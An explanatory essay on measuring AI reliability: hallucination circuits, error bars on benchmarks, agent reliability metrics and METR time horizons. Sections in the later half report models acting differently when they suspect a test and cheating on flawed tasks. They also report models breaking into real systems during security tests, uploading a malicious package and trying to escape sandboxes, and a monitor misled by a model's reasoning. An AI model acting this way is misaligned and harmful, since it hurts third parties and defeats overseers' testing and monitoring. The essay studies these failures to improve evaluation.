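The best-known study of the mechanism behind hallucination is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model of the time. The researchers built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a rhyme. They then traced which features led to a particular answer, and tested the explanation by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model.

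When researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could not find a record of him. This reply came from "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers then strengthened the known-answer features while the model processed the question about Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

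The same circuit can misfire without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated some of the familiarity features, which suppressed the refusal even though the model had no reliable answer. When the researchers weakened those features enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers, whose name was less familiar.

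The statistical account of hallucination uses the singleton rate to estimate how many facts a base model is missing, but the rate doesn't show which of those missing facts an assistant will make up. The circuit suggests that the risk is highest when a user asks for an obscure fact about a familiar name.

Suppose a model lacks the answers to 100 questions about scientists' first papers, half of them about famous scientists. It invents 40 answers about the famous ones and 5 about the others. It therefore invents answers to 45% of the questions overall, but to 80% of those about famous scientists and 10% of the rest. Once we know that fame matters, we can measure the two rates separately. However finely we divide the cases, an error rate can't explain one particular error, but the circuit can, by showing that the model would have declined to answer if the name had seemed less familiar.

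Not all other models behave this way. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that models often declined to describe little-known people or projects and almost never declined for the best-known ones, as we would expect from the circuit. But some models never declined and wrote a confident biography for any name they were given.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* reports a different mechanism in ten smaller open models. The push to answer builds up in the earlier layers, and the signals to abstain arrive later and are often too weak to reverse it. The models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Strengthening the abstaining components, even a thousandfold, did not eliminate these errors. The two studies used different models and kinds of question, so both may be right, but we can't assume that a new model has either mechanism.

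A signal that detects a problem may not prevent it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that perfectly separated invented names from real ones. But the direction also made the words of a refusal less likely, which pushed the output towards fabrication.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases "a biased sample". They often had to change features far beyond their normal strength to get an effect. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

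### Can statistics alone establish reliability?

Scorzato argues in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that every error estimate rests on assumptions that the data cannot fully justify. However much data we collect, infinitely many models will fit it, and for any prediction, some of those models will make it. Newton's laws, for example, passed more than two centuries of tests before physicists found that they do not always hold.

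Scientists face the same problem in traditional science, but they manage it by applying a few assumptions to many phenomena. They can review those assumptions and largely agree on which rival models to take seriously, so they have a basis for estimating how wrong a prediction might be. Nobody knows which details of a neural network's weights and training data matter, so Scorzato counts all of them as assumptions. Nobody can review billions of assumptions, or decide which of the countless similar networks are reasonable rivals.

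Scorzato asks for a short set of rules that determine a network's behaviour, not a complete account of its internal steps. A scientific simulation may involve millions of operations that no expert could follow, but it is enough to understand the few equations that determine them all. On this view, the circuits that Lindsey and colleagues found would make a model's reliability easier to judge only if they led to such a set of rules, and they are a long way from doing so.

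A statistician can reply that estimating an error rate requires only weak assumptions if the sample comes from the cases in question. Scorzato's objection applies when we use that rate to predict errors on later cases, which may not be exchangeable with the sample.

Claims about mechanisms have the same difficulty, because researchers test them on samples too. Li and colleagues measured their probe's 1.7% error rate on positions held out of its training. Suppose researchers use familiarity features to predict whether a model will invent an answer to each of 200 questions, and are right about 170. Their method is 85% accurate, give or take 5 percentage points, for questions like those 200. It may be less accurate for names in another language, or after the developer retrains the model.

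Internal activity can still contain evidence that the answers lack. A model computes its word probabilities from its internal state, so they can't carry more information about the truth than that state does. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a very small model. The model gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question in every sample, so semantic entropy would have missed the error, but its internal state was close to a pattern associated with uncertainty.

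Using evidence from inside a network usually requires statistics, because someone has to learn from labelled examples which patterns matter. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, a classifier trained on the circuit's activity was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own preference at deciding whether to answer or abstain. On two data sets it had not been trained on, the average gain was 6.9 points.

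The two kinds of evidence therefore work best together. Beckmann and colleagues' analysis identified long rides far from the destination as a weak point, which a random sample of ordinary rides would be unlikely to reveal. But researchers still have to count errors on such rides to learn how often the network fails on them.

### Results that need no error rate

We can establish that some outputs are correct without either kind of evidence. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent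 checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it with computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and results already proved, no matter who or what wrote it. If a model produced 1,000 attempts at a proof and 999 contained a mistake, Lean would reject those 999 and accept the other, and the model's failures would not make that proof any less correct. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

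A system trained statistically can therefore produce results whose correctness is not a matter of probability. Scorzato's argument allows for this, because the reliability of an independently checked result depends on the check, and the network only makes the search more efficient. The proof is also hard to reconcile with the view that language models only recombine familiar text, since nobody had written a proof of the hypothesis before. But Lean's check doesn't show how Claude found the proof, or whether Claude has a coherent internal model of the mathematics.

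The verdict also doesn't cover what Claude writes without a check. If Claude gives a patient advice about a drug, no program can derive the right dose from axioms, and the proof is little evidence of how often such advice is wrong. Even a mathematical argument in ordinary English lacks the guarantee until someone translates it into Lean or checks it by hand. We also hear about a proof because it passed, so a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed.

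Checking finished results can't reveal what a system missed, either. If a model fails to prove a conjecture, the conjecture may still be true. Scorzato notes that this matters in work such as regulatory compliance, where it is crucial to know how many cases a system overlooks. Suppose a bank uses a network to flag suspicious payments. Investigators can examine every flagged payment to see whether the suspicion was justified. To estimate how many suspicious payments the network missed, they would have to check a random sample of the payments it did not flag.

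## Do error rates describe agents that take many steps?

The bank's network makes one decision about each payment. An agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to complete a task in a series of actions. To handle a refund request, for example, it might look up the booking, check the airline's rules and issue the refund. Developers usually report the share of tasks that an agent completes. We can estimate this success rate from a sample, just as we can estimate an error rate. But agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

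### Two agents that score 50%

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times. The first always completes the same five tasks and fails the others, while the second completes each task on half of its attempts. Both succeed 50% of the time, but a company could give the first agent the five tasks it can do and leave the rest to its staff. Dividing the tasks this way would not help with the second agent, because it is equally likely to fail at any of them.

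Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish these agents with a measure they call outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The squared term is 1 if p is 0 or 1, and 0 if p is one half, so the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. With only five attempts per task, the second agent would score 0.2 on average, because chance makes it look more consistent than it is.

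Consistency matters most when nobody checks the result. In five attempts at a task, the second agent succeeds at least once 97% of the time, which is the figure that matters to a programmer who can test each attempt and keep a good one. But the agent succeeds all five times only 3% of the time, and an airline that gets the same refund request from five customers cares about that figure.

An agent can get a high consistency score by repeatedly failing the same tasks. An agent that succeeds on only 10% of its attempts scores at least 0.64. If it improves until it succeeds on half its attempts at each task, its score falls to 0. Consistency scores are therefore easiest to compare between agents with similar success rates.

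### Small errors over many steps

If each step goes right with probability p, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the task, then:

chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 37% of 100-step tasks, while one that gets 99.9% right completes 90%. A test of 200 single steps could easily fail to show the difference, since the first agent would make two errors on average and the second would usually make none.

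Steps are rarely independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It underestimates how many tasks an agent completes if the agent repairs its mistakes. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs nine in ten of those mistakes completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. The formula also gives too low a figure if mistakes are concentrated in hard tasks. An agent that makes no mistakes on half of its 100-step tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the rest still has an average error rate of 1%, but it completes 57% of the tasks.

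The formula is too optimistic if errors become more likely as a task goes on. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of error on each of its first 50 steps and a 1% chance on each later step, perhaps because it loses track of what it has done. It completes 95% of 50-step tasks. From that rate, the formula would predict that it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, but it completes only 58%. The taxi network that Beckmann and colleagues studied was similarly most likely to lose the taxi's location on long rides.

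One early mistake can also mislead every later step. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a research agent's search fails because of a server error, and the agent concludes that there are no results. Its later steps may all be reasonable given that conclusion, but its report will still be wrong. They also cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which became erratic in long conversations in 2023, leading Microsoft to limit conversation length. Rabanser and colleagues leave how errors build up over long sessions to future work, so their results don't show how fast this happens. For now, the safest way to estimate an agent's success rate on 100-step tasks is to test it on tasks of that length.

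### Twelve measures of reliability

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that we can't yet apply this definition to agents. Nobody has settled which requests an agent will receive or under what conditions it will work. It's also unclear what counts as failure, since an agent may reach the right outcome by breaking a rule.

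They instead use four concerns that recur in the safety standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way each time. Robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is whether its confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety, which they define narrowly, is how much harm it does when it breaks the rules of its task. They divide these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

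| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between attempts in how often they use each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one attempt's list of actions into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e to the power −v, where v is the average variation in cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their means |
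| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail, divided by the normal rate, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the expected calibration error |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
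| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it breaks one (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The Brier measure alone represents predictability, because it covers the other two.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated airline customers and can change bookings or pay refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

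### Accuracy improved faster than reliability

Over the 24 months covered, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, possibly because τ-bench's tasks are more structured.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could so that a model would always pick its most probable next token. Small differences in how computers round numbers can still change the result. Agents usually chose similar types of action on each attempt but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA.

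Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their attempts vary more. The measure may also explain part of the result, because a weak model that keeps failing the same tasks gets a high consistency score.

Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. An agent could therefore have more trouble with a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" than with a broken tool.

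Calibration improved noticeably, particularly in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. A user could therefore better estimate how many tasks an agent would fail, without knowing which ones. The newest models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

These results come from only two benchmarks, and each benchmark used only one program to connect the models to their tools. The τ-bench results rest on 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Leaving out the faulty tasks improved predictability for nearly every agent, since a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. The gap between accuracy and reliability is well documented on these tests, but it may be larger or smaller in other kinds of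 work.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would need no separate measure of reliability, because a model that never fails is automatically consistent, but they point out that current models are far from perfect. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the Princeton researchers ask the US standards agency NIST to make reliability a standard goal of testing. They want testers to repeat each task under varied conditions and report whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. They also recommend publishing records of each attempt, since a final score doesn't show whether an agent skipped an identity check on the way to the right result.

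### Why severe failures stay out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as:

safety = 1 − chance of a violation × average severity of violations

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records in 1% of tasks and otherwise follows the rules. Deletion has the maximum severity of 1, so the agent's safety score is 0.99. If it scores 0.70 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety in the average would raise its overall score from 0.70 to 0.77, making a dangerous agent look better. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint, so that improvements elsewhere can't make up for a decline in safety.

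The safety score is still an average, so it can hide the same problem. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, although most companies would much prefer it to the one that deletes records. The comment to NIST recommends also reporting the worst outcomes and the whole spread of severity.

Testing alone can't establish very low rates of severe failure. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without any such failure. Besides testing, nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail, but no comparable list exists for agents.

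### When a test changes the behaviour

All of these measures depend on an agent behaving in tests as it would in ordinary use, but an agent that recognises a test may behave more carefully. Suppose an agent takes forbidden shortcuts in 30% of ordinary tasks but in only 5% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises every test, 1,000 tests will give a rate of about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. With 100,000 tests the margin shrinks to 0.14 points, but the estimate is still about 25 points below the rate in ordinary tasks.

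Recent models often consider that they may be under test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) warns more generally that several properties that make systems possible to monitor are weakening. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned being tested 1–2% of the time, compared with 20.6% for later experimental models. The trend isn't steadily upward, since Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. These figures count only what models write, so a lower figure could mean that a model suspects fewer tests or that it mentions its suspicions less often.

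Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' suspicion of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to Hobbhahn, removing models' awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that tempted models to cheat. When a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative and also describes an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring on which Fable 5.2 still cheated, so a low rate in obvious traps may not carry over to other work.

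Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and a correct description moved them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. This may partly explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

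### Models that treated the real internet as a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were asked to find a piece of data hidden on a fictional company's network and told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

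Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have relied only on the models' statements about their beliefs. Anthropic now identifies two problems in the incidents, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

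In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and fifteen systems installed it. Anthropic reran the model from points in the middle of the incident, altering the evidence that the internet was real. Clearer evidence had little effect on the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual tool outputs from the incident, without the earlier steps, were much more likely to read those outputs as signs of a real system. A test of single steps would therefore have missed the problem, because the model's judgement depended on what it had already done.

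Another model, used only for internal research, spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It eventually corrected this mistake and stopped the attack, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on. Someone who saw only the original run would have judged the model too favourably.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered that company, partly because it shared the fictional company's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An error rate would count these cases as the same kind of failure, although clearer instructions would probably have helped with Opus 4.7 and might have made little difference to Mythos 5.

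The incidents also show why a second system may not be an independent check. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of tasks and a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If the two errors are independent, harm gets past the monitor in one task in 1,000. But one of Anthropic's monitors, which read both the models' reasoning and their actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. The monitor had accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation, so their errors were not independent. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the monitor's input, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

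Anthropic found no sign that the models hid evidence, coordinated with other agents or pursued goals of their own. It searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe. Most of those records probably didn't involve a comparable situation, so the near-zero rate from dividing seven runs by 481 million is probably too low for models in such a situation.

In a separate security test, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. This rate comes from one exercise with the usual security safeguards switched off.

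### Measuring the difference between tests and use

A statistician can reply that developers can also measure how an agent reacts to being tested. They can collect data from real use, vary their test conditions and estimate how much the agent's behavior in tests differs from its behavior in real use.

*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI removes identifying details from recent real conversations and replays them with a new model before release. This should make the test cases more representative and give the model fewer reasons to suspect it is being tested. The method is harder to apply to agents because a new model may take actions for which the old record contains no response. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines this kind of simulation with fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and explains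 where each falls short.

Varying the conditions of a test can reveal what a model is reacting to, as Hsu and Arnesen did by changing the test's stated purpose. After the incidents, Anthropic built a similar security exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic also tested whether models would try to break out of a restricted environment during ordinary software work. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. The recklessness explanation had suggested which other situations to test, and counting then showed how common the behaviour was. But in the security exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

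OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between how models behave in tests and in use. Suppose earlier models made safe decisions 10 percentage points less often in tests than in use. A new model that scores 80% in tests should then reach about 90% in use if the gap stays the same, but the gap may change. In peralice's experiment, the same added line lowered the rate of cheating by 4 points in Fable 5.1 and by 27 in Fable 5.2, so a correction based on the earlier version would have been badly wrong for the later one.

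Collecting data from real use also means that some failures must happen before they can be counted. An airline can correct a wrong refund, but some harm is irreversible. Realistic tests can cause harm too. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that after the incident, the institute restricted that access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. These changes make the tests safer but may also make them easier to tell from real use.

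Developers also can't vary a condition they haven't thought of. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, and its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. If a model could tell every test from real use, no number of tests would show how it behaves in real use. Records of real use could show this, but only for situations that had already arisen.

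## What should developers measure and report about errors?

Developers usually report a benchmark result as a single number, such as 80%. That score depends partly on luck, because another set of similar questions would have given a different one. This sampling error is the easiest weakness in a score to address, since developers can calculate it from results they already have.

### Error bars for a benchmark score

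GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions. If we treat them as a random sample from a large pool of similar questions, the standard error of a score s on n questions is:

standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

For a score of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the model's accuracy on the whole pool of questions could plausibly be from 74% to 86%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers report the standard error and the number of questions beside every score.

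The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they are not. A benchmark called MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. If a model that solves a problem in one language always solves it in the other nine, the 2,500 questions carry no more information than 250, and the true standard error is about 3.2 times what the formula gives. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for questions that belong together:

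clustered error² = ordinary error² + (1/n²) × sum over related pairs of (score 1 − average) × (score 2 − average)

Each pair of related questions counts twice in the sum. The added term is positive if a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together. In results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary standard error on MGSM and 3 times on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

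A score also varies because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. Developers can reduce this variation by averaging the scores of several answers to each question. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, four answers per question halve the variance of the overall score. Even unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

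Some developers instead set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model nearly always gives its most probable answer. Miller advises against this unless users will run the model that way, because it can change what the test measures. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly across questions, from one third to one. At normal temperature, it scores 67% on average. At zero, it correctly answers every question where that chance was above one half and misses the rest, so it scores 75%.

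### Is one model better than another?

Suppose model A answers 158 of the 198 questions correctly and model B answers 168, a lead of 5 points. If we know only the two totals, the 95% interval for the difference is 7.5 points either way, so the lead could easily be luck. But both models answered the same questions, so the interval should also account for how often they disagreed. If only B was right on 15 questions and only A was right on 5, the interval shrinks to 4.4 points either way, and luck becomes an unlikely explanation. If the split was 35 to 25, the lead is still 5 points, but the interval is 7.6 points either way.

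Miller calls this paired comparison a "free" gain in precision because it needs no further testing. It can also reverse the conclusion about which model is better. In Miller's invented example, one model scores higher on two of three benchmarks, but after accounting for pairing and related questions, only the other model's single win is too large to attribute to chance.

Developers can also calculate beforehand whether a test is large enough to detect a given difference. Under Miller's assumptions, detecting a true difference of 3 points four times in five takes about 1,000 questions. With 198 questions and one answer to each, the smallest difference a test could detect that reliably is 13.2 points. Ten answers to each question would lower this to 7.5 points.

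Leaderboards make many comparisons at once, which raises the risk that at least one apparent difference is due to chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. In the paper's comparison of six real models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs seemed to differ, but only three still did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

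Even large benchmarks leave some rankings unsettled. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed nine 2024 models' scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, including the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The gaps of 1.5 points or more were significant. Chandrahas had only overall scores, so could not run a paired test, which compares models' answers question by question. Such a test would probably have found fewer doubtful gaps, so three is best read as an upper limit.

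### Which questions does the score describe?

All of these intervals treat the benchmark as a sample from a larger set of questions. The error is different when only the benchmark itself is of interest. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on this fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions similar to those in the set.

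Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question and scores 80% on GPQA-Diamond. One run establishes its benchmark accuracy exactly, but its generalised accuracy, meaning its accuracy on questions of that kind, is still uncertain by about 5.6 points either way. One model can therefore clearly beat another on the benchmark without enough evidence to tell which has the higher generalised accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that the simple formula gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals for generalised accuracy are valid, but repeated trials can narrow them.

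The NIST researchers narrow the intervals further with a generalised linear mixed model, a standard tool in other sciences. A simple version gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the chance of a right answer, and the question difficulties follow a bell curve centred on zero. A model with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, 35% for one with a difficulty of 2, and 97% for one with a difficulty of −2. Averaging p over the bell curve gives the model's generalised accuracy. The extra precision requires more assumptions, such as the shape of the curve, though evaluators can check some of them against the data.

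The researchers applied the method to 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (an exam in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. Questions that their writers had labelled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates and expert-level had nearly the same median difficulty for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and language models, or the labels were wrong for people too. An unexpectedly difficult question may have a faulty answer key, so the difficulty estimates can help evaluators decide which questions to recheck.

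The fitted statistical model also separates differences in accuracy between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the language models answered repeated questions more consistently, but their accuracy varied more between questions. Staff could therefore learn which table questions not to give such a model, while knowing the question would help them less on the logic task.

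AI 800-3 uses a statistical model of test results, not of the network that produced them, so its method would work equally well on 22 students' results. It therefore doesn't depend on the claim about construction, that a trained network is itself a fitted statistical model. It relies on a limited form of the claim about measurement, that error rates on a sample of questions are evidence about error rates on similar questions.

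How much a confidence interval on a benchmark score helps depends on how closely the benchmark's questions resemble the ones users will ask. Miller calls the larger pool of questions hypothetical and unseen, and nobody drew GPQA-Diamond's questions from it at random. The benchmark's creators kept questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A chemist's everyday questions would not pass that filter, and the interval does not account for that difference. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman list as open questions whether benchmarks measure the abilities they name and how well tests before release predict a system's performance afterwards.

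Error bars also can't show whether a model saw the test questions during training. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST responded in July 2026 with a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see.

### Errors on a scale of human time

A model's percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the tasks were. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore reports a model's time horizon, the length of task the model is expected to complete with 50% probability. METR measures length by the time a skilled person needs for the task, which is usually much longer than the AI takes.

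METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(human time)

The curve resembles NIST's but uses the logarithm of the time humans take instead of an estimated difficulty. If a model's horizon is two hours and b is 0.6, it should complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its predicted success rate is 80% on tasks of about 24 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% ones, because those would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

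METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described models' abilities as improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, and the update found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The update also added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones.

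GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier work. It compares the human times to those of a new employee who doesn't know the project. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

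The horizon comes from a fitted curve, so it depends on the tasks and the shape of the curve. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a curve that could bend. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, the time taken made almost no difference to how hard a task was for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a factor of ten. Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a straight line did.

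The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, so it relied on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, so the trend is better established than any one model's horizon. An error that grew with task length could still change the trend, for example if METR had recruited more skilled people for harder tasks.

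Extrapolating the trend to ordinary work requires a further assumption. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based projections with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies measured on their own work. This is a criticism of the projections rather than of METR's measurements, but it shows that a correct measurement on one set of tasks may be a poor guide to performance on another.

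### Rules that ask for an accuracy figure

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Developers must state the level of accuracy, and the metric they used, in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover the accuracy a buyer can expect, any known circumstances that could change it and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Reporting performance by group could have exposed the problem with the skin-cancer network described earlier, which had an error rate of 2% overall and 50% on dark skin.

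Neither article specifies which metric to use, how many cases to test, or whether to give an interval. A developer could report 95% accuracy after testing 100 cases, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or after testing 100,000, with a margin of about 0.1.

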